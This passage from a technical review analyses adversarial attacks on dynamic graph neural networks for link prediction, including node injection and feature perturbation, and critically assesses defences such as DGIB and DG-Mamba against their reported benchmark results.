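Zhang's attack also uses a different standard of plausibility. Instead of a strict cap on the size of the changes, it mainly penalises readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change speed abruptly. The second penalty adds up terms of the form

$$|x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}|.$$

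Speeds of 60, 50 and 40 give a penalty of 0, while speeds of 60, 60 and 20 give a penalty of 40. A large false slowdown can therefore pass as a real traffic jam if it develops gradually and across several sensors. Sharma and colleagues' rule limits the amount of change but not its pattern, so it could allow an author's vocabulary to move from databases to biology overnight while their co-authors' vocabulary stayed the same.

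### SFIA: new nodes with designed features

An attacker who can't edit other people's attributes can still open new accounts and fill in their profiles. Jiang and Xia (2024), in *Adversarial attacks against dynamic graph neural networks via node injection*, built an attack on this idea called SFIA (Structural Fragility-based Dynamic Graph Node Injection Attack). It has four steps:

1. It chooses when to attack, using a weight for each period.
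2. It looks for structurally fragile edges and uses them to select a set of target nodes.
3. It links the malicious nodes to these targets in series.
4. It optimises the malicious nodes' features.

SFIA thus combines a structural attack with a feature attack. The new links determine which nodes receive the false information, and the optimised features determine its content. This removes the main limitation of each method used alone, because the attacker no longer depends on existing edges to spread a feature change or on existing feature vectors to make a new edge effective.

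A GCN illustrates why the choice of targets matters. If a target has $d$ links and the attacker connects it to a fake node with $k$ links in total, the fake node's vector enters the target's sum with the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d+2)(k+1)}}.$$

A fake node with one link has a weight of 0.41 if the target had one link before and 0.15 if it had 20. At a target that had 20 links, a genuine neighbour with 20 links has a weight of only 0.05, a third of the fake node's. Giving the fake node 20 links lowers its weight at each such target to 0.05 but lets it reach 20 targets. An attacker limited by the number of fake nodes rather than edges may prefer this, although an account that suddenly makes 20 contacts is easier to notice.

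Jiang and Xia tested SFIA on data sets from four fields. When they injected fake nodes equal to 1% of the original node count, link prediction recall fell by 17.4% and MRR by 14.3%, while node classification accuracy fell by 8.7%. In a network the size of the Wikipedia data, 1% would be 92 accounts.

Recall is the share of true links that the model finds. MRR depends mostly on the top of the ranking, because a true link's reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when it slips from first to second place but by only 0.025 when it slips from 20th to 40th. A 14.3% drop would take an MRR of 0.50 to 0.43 if the figure is relative, or to 0.36 if it is in percentage points. The drops in recall and MRR together suggest that SFIA makes the model miss some true links and rank others lower.

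### Do injected features keep working?

SFIA's figures don't measure how long the damage to predictions lasts once genuine activity continues. Dai and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing MemFreezing with two older injection attacks, FakeNode and TDGIA. FakeNode designs both the links and the features of its fake nodes, while TDGIA attaches nodes at weak points in the graph and optimises them by gradient descent. Across four models and three networks, with 1% of nodes targeted, FakeNode lowered link prediction accuracy by an average of five percentage points at the moment of attack, and TDGIA by nine. After 50 steps, the average loss in accumulated accuracy was zero for FakeNode and below one point for TDGIA.

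Both attacks were designed for static graphs, so unlike SFIA, neither includes a choice of timing. SFIA's effect might last longer or be larger at first, but testing this would require letting the graph keep growing after the injection.

MemFreezing is the closest recent example of an attack on dynamic link prediction that optimises features. Like a feature attack, it uses gradient descent, but it optimises the content of new events without changing the attributes of existing nodes. Recent poisoning attacks on event streams focus on the events themselves. *LoReTTA* and the High Impact Attack of Jeon and colleagues both insert and delete events.

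No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have optimised changes to existing nodes' features to attack dynamic link prediction and reported their effect separately. *DG-Mamba* (2024) comes close, with tests that use unoptimised Gaussian noise on features and NETTACK, a targeted attack developed for static graphs that can alter either a node's edges or its features. A NETTACK score therefore doesn't by itself show the effect of optimised feature changes. *Fight Fire with Fire*, by Li, Di and colleagues, develops a defence for dynamic graphs against injected nodes with designed edges and features, but it protects predictions of node labels, not of links.

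### Benchmarks without real features

This gap exists mainly because Radoslaw, UCI and the Reddit hyperlink network have no node features, only the random placeholders that Sharma and colleagues gave them. These numbers help a model tell nodes apart but contain no information about them, so changing them is closer to confusing the nodes' identities than to falsifying their attributes.

Random numbers also make the limit on feature changes meaningless. If each node keeps the same numbers throughout, the natural change is zero and the rule allows no attack. If the numbers are new in every snapshot and lie between 0 and 1, each node's features change by an average of 3.3 per step, so the attacker would be allowed to make large changes, but only to noise.

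Event-stream benchmarks have a similar problem. In the Wikipedia and Reddit data that Dai and colleagues used, the text features belong to events, and new nodes start with feature vectors of zeros. Their largest network, of messages between Wikipedia users, has no event features, so they set every event's features to zero. If MemFreezing optimised the content of its false events on that network as described, a simple check for non-zero values would have exposed those events.

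DBLP-5 could fill part of the gap, since it already combines ten snapshots with real features. Researchers could train models to predict future co-authors and compare edge changes, feature changes and injected authors on the same targets. They would also need to decide what an attacker can realistically alter. An author can change the words in a paper, but can't directly change the resulting vector. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) compares word-replacement and vector-altering attacks on static graphs, under matched limits on similarity to the original. The same comparison on a dynamic graph would show how effective feature attacks remain when the attacker has to write plausible text.

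## Compressing the representation: the Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck

A false link or an invented profile can distort a prediction only if the model uses it, so one possible defence is to train the model to use as little of its input as it can. Yuan and colleagues did this with the Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck (DGIB), a snapshot model that they tested on altered edges and node features.

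### Keeping only what predicts the target

The information bottleneck is a general training principle from the late 1990s. A model turns its input $X$ into a representation $Z$ and predicts the target $Y$ from $Z$ alone. Training looks for the representation that minimises

$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The first term rewards the model for keeping information about the target. The second penalizes it for keeping information about the input, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty.

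*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which compressing the representation should help against an attacker. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, lies between 0 and 10 when the label is positive and between −10 and 0 when it is negative, so its sign always matches the label. A weaker feature, $x_2$, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

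A representation that keeps only the sign of $x_1$ holds one bit about the label and one bit about the input. One that keeps both signs still holds one bit about the label, but 1.47 bits about the input. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is −0.90 for the smaller representation and −0.85 for the larger, so training should discard $x_2$. An attacker who can shift each feature by 1 could reverse the sign of $x_2$ every time, but the model would no longer use it.

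In practice, the bottleneck classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained on this problem relied on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, and shifting $x_2$ by 1 was enough to fool it. They suggest that approximations in the objective or the training procedure could be responsible.

Link prediction would remain difficult to protect even with perfect training, because an attacker can falsify relevant information, which the bottleneck is meant to keep. In the earlier example of Ana and Dev, deleting one contact between Cleo and Dev changed the prediction because that contact was informative.

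### How DGIB compresses a sequence of snapshots

DGIB extends GIB, a model for static graphs that Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Graph Information Bottleneck*. GIB treats the graph's edges only as candidates. It randomly samples from each node's candidate neighbours, using learned probabilities, and passes messages only along the sampled edges. It then adds noise to the resulting node vectors.

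In DGIB, the candidates for node $v$ at time $t$ come from both the current and the previous snapshot. If an attacker deletes a link from one snapshot only, the model may still find the neighbour in the one before. An attention mechanism gives each candidate a value $\phi$, and the model samples neighbours in one of two ways:

- **DGIB-Bern** decides on each candidate separately, keeping it with probability $\phi$ (a Bernoulli distribution). It can keep all of a node's neighbours or none.
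- **DGIB-Cat** makes the candidates compete, because their probabilities sum to one (a categorical distribution). In GIB, the categorical version draws a fixed number of neighbours this way, with repeats allowed.

The training loss penalises choices that depart from a uniform reference. For a node with $n$ candidates, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Bern}(\phi)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(1/n)\big] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Cat}(\phi)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Cat}(1/n)\big],$$

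where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a node has four candidates. In the categorical version, giving all four a probability of 0.25 costs nothing, giving one of them 0.7 and the others 0.1 each costs 0.64 bits, and always choosing the same one costs two bits. In the Bernoulli version, keeping each candidate with probability 0.9 costs 5.5 bits in total. The model therefore has to gain something in prediction before it relies heavily on particular edges.

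DGIB compresses node features with noise. It draws each node's vector from a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. A second penalty grows as this distribution differs more from a reference distribution. The noise limits how much information the vector can carry, because two inputs that lead to nearly the same mean become hard to tell apart.

The last component concerns time. Yuan and colleagues first tried running GIB on each snapshot and combining the results with an LSTM. On ACT, a data set of student actions in an online course, this model predicted well during training but reached an average AUC of only 86.6% on the test snapshots, against 88.4% for DGIB-Cat. They concluded that each snapshot's representation had become good at predicting the next snapshot without helping to predict the last. They therefore added what they call a consensual constraint, which applies a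 bottleneck between the earlier representations $Z_1,\dots,Z_{T-1}$ and the final one:

$$-I(Y_T;Z_T) + \beta_2\, I(Z_1,\dots,Z_{T-1};Z_T).$$

The name is somewhat misleading, because nothing in this expression requires the representations to agree. It penalizes all the information that the final representation takes from the earlier ones, so only information useful for the prediction is worth keeping. The comparison that motivated the constraint is also unclear, because according to the paper's appendix, DGIB-Cat was trained for that comparison on the same objective as the adapted GIB, without the constraint.

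Nobody can compute these mutual information terms exactly for a real graph, so training uses bounds. The term for the target becomes the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$. DGIB mixes its two objectives with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and because both contain the same cross-entropy, the total simplifies to

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\beta_1 \sum_t \big(\mathcal A_t + \mathcal F_t\big) + (1-\alpha)\beta_2\, \mathcal C.$$

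$\mathcal A_t$ is the edge penalty, $\mathcal F_t$ is the feature penalty, and $\mathcal C$ is the penalty for information from earlier representations. DGIB is an attention model with random edges, noisy vectors and these three extra penalties, none of which is defined in terms of an attack.

### What the tests change

Yuan and colleagues tested future link prediction on three networks. COLLAB contains 23,035 authors and their joint papers over 16 years, Yelp contains customers' reviews of businesses over 24 months, and ACT contains students' actions on a course website over 30 days. They trained on the early snapshots and tested on the last five (COLLAB) or eight (Yelp and ACT). Unlike most benchmarks in this field, COLLAB and Yelp have informative node features, made with word2vec from paper abstracts and reviews.

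The "structure attack" removes one of five types of link. In COLLAB the types are research fields, such as data mining or visualization, and in ACT they are clusters of similar actions.

The paper describes this test in two incompatible ways. According to its list of settings, the links disappear from the training and validation graphs, so the test would measure whether a model can cope with a kind of link it has never seen. According to its results section, the models train on clean data and the changes affect only the test snapshots, so it would measure whether a trained model can cope with gaps in its input. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), set apart one link type in the same way (data mining in COLLAB, pizza in Yelp) but presented this as a change in the data distribution, without an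 attacker.

The "feature attack" adds random noise to every feature of every node:

$$x' = x + \lambda\, r\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0,1),$$

where $r$ is the typical size of the original features and $\lambda$ is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. *DG-Mamba* uses similar tests and calls them "non-targeted (random)", which is a more accurate description.

The only optimised attack is NETTACK, a method designed to make static graph models misclassify chosen nodes. Yuan and colleagues used a GAT (graph attention network) as the surrogate model and allowed one to four changes. For evasion they attacked every test snapshot, and for poisoning the whole data set. NETTACK strongly favours edge changes over feature changes, according to Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

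Yuan and colleagues say they followed NETTACK's default procedure for selecting target nodes, but they leave out important details. The procedure selects 40 targets, half of them by how confidently a model assigns them to the correct class, as Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. Yuan and colleagues do not say what the classes were in a link prediction task. Forty targets with four changes each would also mean only 160 changes per snapshot, in a network that averages about 9,500 links per snapshot. Yet the attack lowered DySAT's AUC on COLLAB from 88.8% to 51.4%, so either it had many more targets or the scores cover only links near the targets.

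### Smaller losses or a higher starting point?

The next table gives AUC in per cent, with the loss in percentage points in brackets. GAT is the static model that DGIB builds on. RGCN is a static defence that represents nodes as normal distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features.

| Data | Model | Clean | One link type removed | Feature noise, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | DySAT | 88.8 | 76.6 (−12.2) | 58.3 (−30.5) |
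| COLLAB | GAT | 88.3 | 77.3 (−11.0) | 58.1 (−30.1) |
| COLLAB | RGCN | 88.2 | 78.7 (−9.6) | 61.3 (−26.9) |
| COLLAB | GIB | 91.4 | 80.9 (−10.5) | 61.9 (−29.5) |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Bern | 92.2 | 83.6 (−8.6) | 63.5 (−28.6) |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Cat | 92.7 | 84.2 (−8.5) | 64.0 (−28.7) |
| ACT | DySAT | 78.5 | 66.6 (−12.0) | 61.9 (−16.6) |
| ACT | GAT | 85.1 | 77.6 (−7.5) | 66.1 (−19.0) |
| ACT | RGCN | 87.2 | 82.7 (−4.6) | 68.5 (−18.7) |
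| ACT | GIB | 92.3 | 87.0 (−5.3) | 72.2 (−20.2) |
| ACT | DGIB-Bern | 94.5 | 87.8 (−6.7) | 73.1 (−21.4) |
| ACT | DGIB-Cat | 94.9 | 88.3 (−6.6) | 73.9 (−21.0) |

A version of DGIB has the highest final score in every column, but also the highest clean score. When one link type disappears from COLLAB, DGIB-Cat finishes 7.6 points ahead of DySAT. It was already 3.9 points ahead on clean data, so about half of the lead comes from a smaller drop in score. On ACT, the scores of GIB and RGCN drop less than DGIB's, and DGIB-Cat's small lead over GIB comes entirely from its higher clean score.

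Mild feature noise was far more damaging than removing links. On COLLAB, DGIB-Cat lost 28.7 points under this noise, slightly less than GAT and slightly more than RGCN. On ACT, both DGIB versions lost more points than any other model in the table. GAT's ACT scores under noise are doubtful because the paper gives the same three numbers for another baseline, GroupDRO, which suggests a copying error.

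Comparing models by points lost favours those that start with low scores. GAE, a static autoencoder, lost only 3.1 points when one link type disappeared from COLLAB, but it had started at 77.2. A useful alternative is the share of its lead over guessing that each model kept. With mild noise on COLLAB, DGIB-Cat kept 33%, RGCN 30% and GAT 21%. By this measure DGIB-Cat resists noise slightly better than RGCN, but the difference depends on the choice of measure.

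TD-PGD damaged EvolveGCN easily, but this weakness under optimised attacks is not a general sensitivity to missing edges. When a link type was removed, EvolveGCN lost slightly less than DySAT on COLLAB and ACT, though on Yelp it lost 24.4 points, almost twice DySAT's 12.8.

For NETTACK, the table below gives the average AUC over the four attack sizes, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Data | Model | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning |
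|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | DySAT | 88.8 | 64.1 (−27.8%) | 57.4 (−35.4%) |
| COLLAB | GAT | 88.3 | 62.9 (−28.7%) | 55.6 (−37.1%) |
| COLLAB | RGCN | 88.2 | 64.0 (−27.5%) | 57.7 (−34.5%) |
| COLLAB | GIB | 91.4 | 66.0 (−27.7%) | 59.9 (−34.4%) |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Bern | 92.2 | 68.7 (−25.5%) | 61.3 (−33.5%) |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Cat | 92.7 | 67.4 (−27.2%) | 60.6 (−34.7%) |
| ACT | DySAT | 78.5 | 61.4 (−21.8%) | 57.6 (−26.7%) |
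| ACT | GAT | 85.1 | 65.2 (−23.4%) | 62.1 (−27.0%) |
| ACT | RGCN | 87.2 | 68.3 (−21.7%) | 64.4 (−26.2%) |
| ACT | GIB | 92.3 | 72.3 (−21.7%) | 68.0 (−26.4%) |
| ACT | DGIB-Bern | 94.5 | 83.4 (−11.7%) | 69.7 (−26.2%) |
| ACT | DGIB-Cat | 94.9 | 74.0 (−22.0%) | 69.7 (−26.6%) |

DGIB-Bern's advantage over GIB stands out under evasion attacks on ACT, where its score fell by 11.7% and GIB's by 21.7%. DGIB-Bern finished 11.1 points ahead, and only 2.2 of those points came from its higher score on clean data. Under poisoning attacks on the same dataset, the two scores fell by nearly the same proportion, 26.2% and 26.4%.

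DGIB-Cat shows no comparable gain. Its drop on ACT under evasion was slightly larger than GIB's, and it already had nearly all of its 1.4-point lead over GIB on COLLAB before the attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Bernoulli version suits targeted attacks because it uses prior information, while the categorical version is "non-informative". But they compare both versions with a non-informative reference, so this explanation doesn't fit their definitions.

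The Yelp results are some further support for DGIB-Bern. It scored two points below DySAT on clean data (76.9 against 78.9) but 1.6 points above it under evasion attacks, so its lead under attack can't be explained by a higher clean score.

DGIB is therefore more robust in two cases. Its performance drops less when a link type is removed from COLLAB, and its Bernoulli version better resists NETTACK evasion, especially on ACT. It also leads under poisoning on ACT, after link removal on ACT and in most of the noise tests, mainly because it predicts better on clean data. Those leads are still useful to someone choosing a model, but they aren't evidence that compression stops attacks.

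Even the ACT result needs to be replicated. Each score is an average of five runs, and the standard deviations under evasion are mostly about 0.1, often well below those on clean data. That would be surprising if each run had trained a new model. If the runs instead re-tested a single trained model, its resistance may have been partly luck.

The comparison also favours DGIB in two ways. DGIB used one layer while the baselines used two, so the effect of an edited edge had fewer steps in which to spread. Yuan and colleagues also chose DGIB's compression settings for the best balance between clean and attacked performance, so the attacks influenced the choice of model.

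### What the parts of DGIB contribute

Experiments that change only one part of DGIB avoid most of these problems. Yuan and colleagues removed each penalty from DGIB-Bern in turn and ran NETTACK with two changes. They compared the scores under attack, but the drops in AUC are more informative, so the table gives those in points.

| Version | COLLAB clean | Evasion loss | Poisoning loss | ACT clean | Evasion loss | Poisoning loss |
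|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1 | 19.3 | 30.9 | 94.5 | 8.7 | 23.7 |
| No consensual constraint | 91.4 | 20.0 | 30.8 | 92.4 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| No edge penalty | 93.2 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 95.2 | 22.1 | 28.3 |
| No feature penalty | 86.2 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 91.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |

The edge penalty is the only part that clearly reduces the loss in all four comparisons. It also lowers clean AUC by about one point, which is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On COLLAB, removing the feature penalty lowers the clean score by 5.9 points but doesn't change the poisoning loss, so the penalty's main benefit there seems to be less overfitting. The consensual constraint hardly affects the losses on COLLAB.

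Under evasion on ACT, removing any one of the three parts more than doubles the loss. DGIB-Bern's exceptional result on this data set therefore depends on having all three, and nobody has explained why. The paper attributes the full model's ablation scores on Yelp to DGIB-Bern, but they match DGIB-Cat's scores in the main results, so it is unclear which version was tested.

The clearest evidence that compression helps comes from an experiment on COLLAB in which Yuan and colleagues compared six compression strengths. At the weakest, DGIB-Bern scored 92.9% on clean data and 67.2% after two NETTACK changes at test time. At the strongest, it scored 83.6% and 77.6%. The loss under attack shrank from about 26 points to 6. The lower clean score doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the score under attack also rose by more than ten points. The setting they chose scored 92.1% and 72.8%,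 giving up much of this resistance for better predictions on clean data.

The benefit was smaller under poisoning, where the score rose only from 57.2% to 64.0% over the same range of settings. Compression can reduce the influence of a false edge on a trained model, but when the training data contains false edges, it provides no independent way to identify them.

### Why random noise and transferred attacks miss the worst case

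A robustness claim is about how well a model performs under the most harmful change an attacker could make within the budget. Testing a single attack gives only an upper limit on that performance. If DGIB scores 83% under one attack, its worst-case score is 83% or lower, and it could be much lower if the attack was weak.

Random noise is weak because most of it points in directions that barely change a link's score. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to $d$ features changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the gradient. If $\delta$ has length $r$ and a random direction, the typical change is $\lVert w\rVert r/\sqrt d$. An attacker who aligns $\delta$ with $w$ gets $\lVert w\rVert r$, which is $\sqrt d$ times as much. This factor is 5.7 for the 32 features of one node and 57 for the features of 100 nodes. Real models are not linear, so these factors are only a guide, but they show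 why an optimised feature attack such as Sharma and colleagues' is a different kind of test from random noise.

NETTACK optimises its changes, but for a different model and task. It scores edges with a surrogate, a simplified linear GCN, to find those that change a node's class. It treats each snapshot as a separate static graph, so it cannot coordinate edits over time, and it does not use DGIB's sampling or link predictions. The results suggest that it did not exploit its surrogate closely either. GAT lost 28.7% under evasion on COLLAB, but VGAE, a different static model, lost 32.3%. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred attacks between static models, the attack designed for a given model harmed that model most in 15 of 16 cases.

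The study by Mujkanovic and colleagues is the main evidence that transferred attacks make defences look too good. They sorted 49 published defences for static graphs into categories, chose seven before running any experiments and designed adaptive attacks on each. They measured robustness by the accuracy a model keeps over a range of attack sizes. Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and only two kept a clear advantage in some settings. RGCN, one of DGIB's baselines, was among the seven but not one of those two. They listed GIB among the 49 but did not attack it because it was not built specifically as a defence.

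SVD-GCN shows that a defence can resist one attack and still fail against another. It filters the adjacency matrix much like the SVD defence that helped TGN against LoReTTA on UCI. NETTACK does little damage to this model because the filter removes most of the edges NETTACK adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each possible edge would survive the filter and gave priority to those that would, many of them links to well-connected nodes. Changing 2% of the edges in a citation network then brought accuracy below 24%. The first working version of this attack took three days to develop, while an attack on a simpler filter took half an hour.

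Many defences, including T-SHIELD, look for a property that separates false edges from real ones. *GPromptShield* (2026) points out that an attacker can defeat such defences by choosing false edges that match real ones on that property. DGIB has no fixed rule of this kind, but it uses attention values for a similar purpose. A false neighbour with high attention would get through the sampling, and an attacker with access to the model could search for one.

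More recent work gives a less bleak picture of static defences. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments under uniform conditions and found that defences helped considerably against realistic attackers who don't know the model. On graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class, NETTACK's average misclassification rate fell from 49% to 32% under evasion and from 54% to 24% under poisoning. Adapting another attack, PR-BCD, to the victim model made it only marginally more effective than the transferred version. But Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks built to get around a particular defence, the kind Mujkanovic and colleagues used.

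The same benchmark shows that transferred attacks become weak once a defence is in place. A naive attack that chose edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate, did the most damage in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings. NETTACK's standard choice of targets can instead make models look more fragile than they are, because it can leave out well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. The DGIB scores may therefore be too pessimistic about typical nodes and too optimistic about the worst case.

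Information bottlenecks have proved weak against stronger attacks before. Korshunova and colleagues tested bottleneck models on images and found that they withstood simple gradient attacks well. On handwritten digits, however, a stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero when restarted from enough random points. The models had seemed robust only because their loss surfaces were so flat or irregular that the attacker could no longer use gradients to find harmful changes, a problem called gradient obfuscation. On colour photographs, the strongest attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary models to zero, while the best bottleneck model kept 15.8%, though results varied widely between training runs.

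Gradient obfuscation cannot explain DGIB's published scores, because NETTACK did not use DGIB's gradients. But if a future attack does use them, obfuscation could keep it from finding harmful changes, and researchers could mistake that failure for robustness.

An adaptive attack on DGIB looks feasible with existing methods. It would follow the gradient of the final step's link prediction loss back through every snapshot, as TD-PGD does. Gradients can't pass directly through the random choice of neighbours, but Wu and colleagues already train GIB with a smooth approximation to the sampling (Gumbel-softmax), which an attacker could also use. The attacker would also have to average over several random draws or keep the draws fixed during the search, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for a defence that drops features at random. To guard against gradient obfuscation, the attack should restart from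 different points and, for individual links, also test edge flips directly, as TGA does with its shortlist.

*RGDM* (2026) ran a test of this type on its defence for static graphs, which generates additional graph structure. The attacker knew the defence and altered the final graph used for training, and one version of the attack also followed gradients through the selection of edges. The defence still improved robustness at the only budget tested, a quarter of the edges. The paper does not extend this conclusion to other white-box attacks.

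For DGIB, the most informative version of this experiment would repeat the comparison of compression strengths with a new attack optimised for each setting. If stronger compression still reduced the loss from 25.6 points to about 6, that would be good evidence that the bottleneck protects against edge changes at test time. If the losses became similar at all settings, the earlier benefit would have come from filtering out the particular edges that NETTACK selects.

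## Repairing the graph before predicting: DG-Mamba and other defences

A defender who suspects that some edges are false can try to correct the graph. In graph structure learning, a model learns new edge weights while it learns to predict. Edges that don't help its predictions should get weights near zero, and some methods also add edges that seem to be missing. T-SHIELD, the filter of Lee and colleagues, is a cruder version of this idea because it either keeps or discards each event.

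The main example for snapshots is *DG-Mamba* (AAAI 2025), which has the same first author as DGIB. It combines a fast form of attention, a scan over the sequence of snapshots and a penalty on the learned edges.

### Attention at linear cost

DG-Mamba uses attention to set the edge weights. If $x_v$ is node $v$'s vector after a learned linear transformation, node $u$'s new vector is

$$z_u = \frac{\sum_v \exp(x_u^\top x_v)\, x_v}{\sum_m \exp(x_u^\top x_m)}.$$

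If every node can attend to every other, a network the size of COLLAB needs about 530 million attention weights per snapshot. That number quadruples when the number of nodes doubles.

To avoid this, the model approximates the exponential by a product, $\exp(x_u^\top x_v) \approx \phi(x_u)^\top \phi(x_v)$, where $\phi$ is a function built from random projections. Then

$$z_u \approx \frac{\phi(x_u)^\top \big[\sum_v \phi(x_v)\, x_v^\top\big]}{\phi(x_u)^\top \big[\sum_m \phi(x_m)\big]}.$$

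Neither bracket depends on $u$, so the model can compute both once and reuse them for every node. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The paper calls this kernelised message passing.

However, the paper also describes the sums as covering only $u$'s neighbours in the current and previous snapshots. The brackets would then differ from node to node, so the model couldn't reuse them, but ordinary attention wouldn't have scaled quadratically either. This matters for robustness because a model that attends to all nodes can still use information from the node at the other end of a deleted link, while one that attends only to observed neighbours can only reweight the links that remain.

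The theoretical support for the approximation is weak. The proof limits the chance of an error of $\epsilon$ or more to $\exp(6r/\tau)/(m\epsilon^2)$, where $r$ bounds the length of the vectors, $\tau$ is a temperature setting and $m$ is the number of random projections. This fraction grows without limit as $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ approach zero, although the paper argues that it vanishes.

### Scanning the snapshots

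For longer histories, DG-Mamba uses a state-space model, which carries a hidden state $h$ from one snapshot to the next:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$$

The step size $\Delta_t$ makes the scan selective. In one dimension with $A=-1$ and $B=1$, increasing the step from 0.1 to 2 reduces the share of the old state that is kept from 90% to 14% and raises the new snapshot's weight from 0.10 to 0.86. DG-Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ from the snapshot and the learned links between consecutive snapshots.

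A small step could in principle let the model skip a corrupted snapshot, but the step depends on that same snapshot, so an attacker's edits also influence whether the model skips it. The scan also has limited influence. For each node, its input is the average of the node's features, one number per snapshot, and the model adds the scan's output equally to all of those features. On Yelp and ACT, the best weight for this addition was only 0.05.

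### A penalty on redundant structure

The last component follows the Principle of Relevant Information, which asks for a learned graph $\hat G$ that is simple but still close to the observed graph $G$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PRI}} = H(\hat G) + \beta\, D(\hat G \,\Vert\, G)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is low when a few edges carry most of the weight. $D$ measures the distance from the observed graph. Within each snapshot, the paper replaces $D$ with a penalty on observed edges that receive a low weight.

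DG-Mamba's entropy term has the opposite effect to DGIB's edge penalty. If DG-Mamba measures entropy over each node's neighbours, favouring one of four neighbours lowers that entropy by 0.64 bits, the same amount it added to DGIB-Cat's penalty in the earlier example. The term thus encourages DG-Mamba to rely on a few edges, so the model depends on choosing the right ones.

The distance term doesn't help with that choice, because it penalizes removing a false edge from the observed graph and doesn't reward restoring an edge that the attacker deleted. Only the prediction loss gives the model a training signal about which edges are reliable.

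### Clean and attacked scores

The tests follow the DGIB protocol and share its weaknesses, including the lack of an adaptive attack. The table gives AUC in per cent, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Network | Model | Clean | One link type removed | Feature noise, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | DGIB-Cat | 92.7 | 84.2 (−8.5) | 64.0 (−28.7) |
| COLLAB | DG-Mamba | 93.6 | 92.6 (−1.0) | 68.5 (−25.1) |
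| Yelp | DGIB-Cat | 79.5 | 77.7 (−1.8) | 61.4 (−18.1) |
| Yelp | DG-Mamba | 81.5 | 77.4 (−4.1) | 61.8 (−19.7) |
| ACT | DGIB-Cat | 94.9 | 88.3 (−6.6) | 73.9 (−21.0) |
| ACT | DG-Mamba | 96.7 | 96.1 (−0.5) | 79.4 (−17.3) |

On COLLAB and ACT, removing a link type from the training data hardly affected DG-Mamba. Structure learning alone can't explain this, because two older structure-learning models, RDGSL and TGSL, each lost more than ten points in the same tests. On Yelp, DG-Mamba lost more than DGIB-Cat in both tests.

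The next table gives the relative drop in AUC after one, two and three NETTACK changes.

| Network | Model | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | DGIB-Cat | 12.3%, 23.0%, 33.1% | 21.7%, 34.2%, 40.0% |
| COLLAB | DG-Mamba | 12.6%, 13.6%, 26.5% | 15.1%, 27.9%, 30.6% |
| Yelp | DGIB-Cat | 11.8%, 21.7%, 33.7% | 15.3%, 28.3%, 35.4% |
| Yelp | DG-Mamba | 13.1%, 14.4%, 38.8% | 10.4%, 20.7%, 33.0% |
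| ACT | DGIB-Cat | 10.4%, 19.1%, 28.7% | 15.5%, 27.6%, 32.2% |
| ACT | DG-Mamba | 10.4%, 11.5%, 30.6% | 11.5%, 21.8%, 32.1% |

The poisoning results are fairly convincing, since DG-Mamba lost less performance than DGIB-Cat in all nine cases, although the two were nearly equal on ACT after three changes.

In the evasion tests, the second change lowered DG-Mamba's AUC by only about one point on all three networks, while the third lowered it by 12 to 20 points. The second change lowered every other model's AUC by at least 3.6 points. DG-Mamba's results are odd because nothing in its design explains why two changes should do almost no more harm than one. Without the two-change results, its average drop on Yelp and ACT would be larger than DGIB-Cat's.

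The NETTACK comparison also leaves out DGIB-Bern. Under evasion attacks on ACT, DGIB-Bern averages 83.4% over one to four changes, which is higher than DG-Mamba's 79.8% over one to three.

### Which part provides the robustness?

The penalty on redundant structure is the best candidate for explaining DG-Mamba's robustness. Removing it lowered AUC by 2% to 4% on ACT, the largest effect of any component, while removing the scan lowered AUC by about 1% to 3% on COLLAB and ACT. But both components also improved predictions on clean data, so the ablation doesn't show how much either one reduces the loss under attack. The ablation also doesn't cover the removal of a link type, where DG-Mamba's lead is largest.

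Kernelised message passing makes the model faster but not more robust. Replacing it with ordinary graph attention and an LSTM raised clean AUC on COLLAB from 93.6% to 94.0%.

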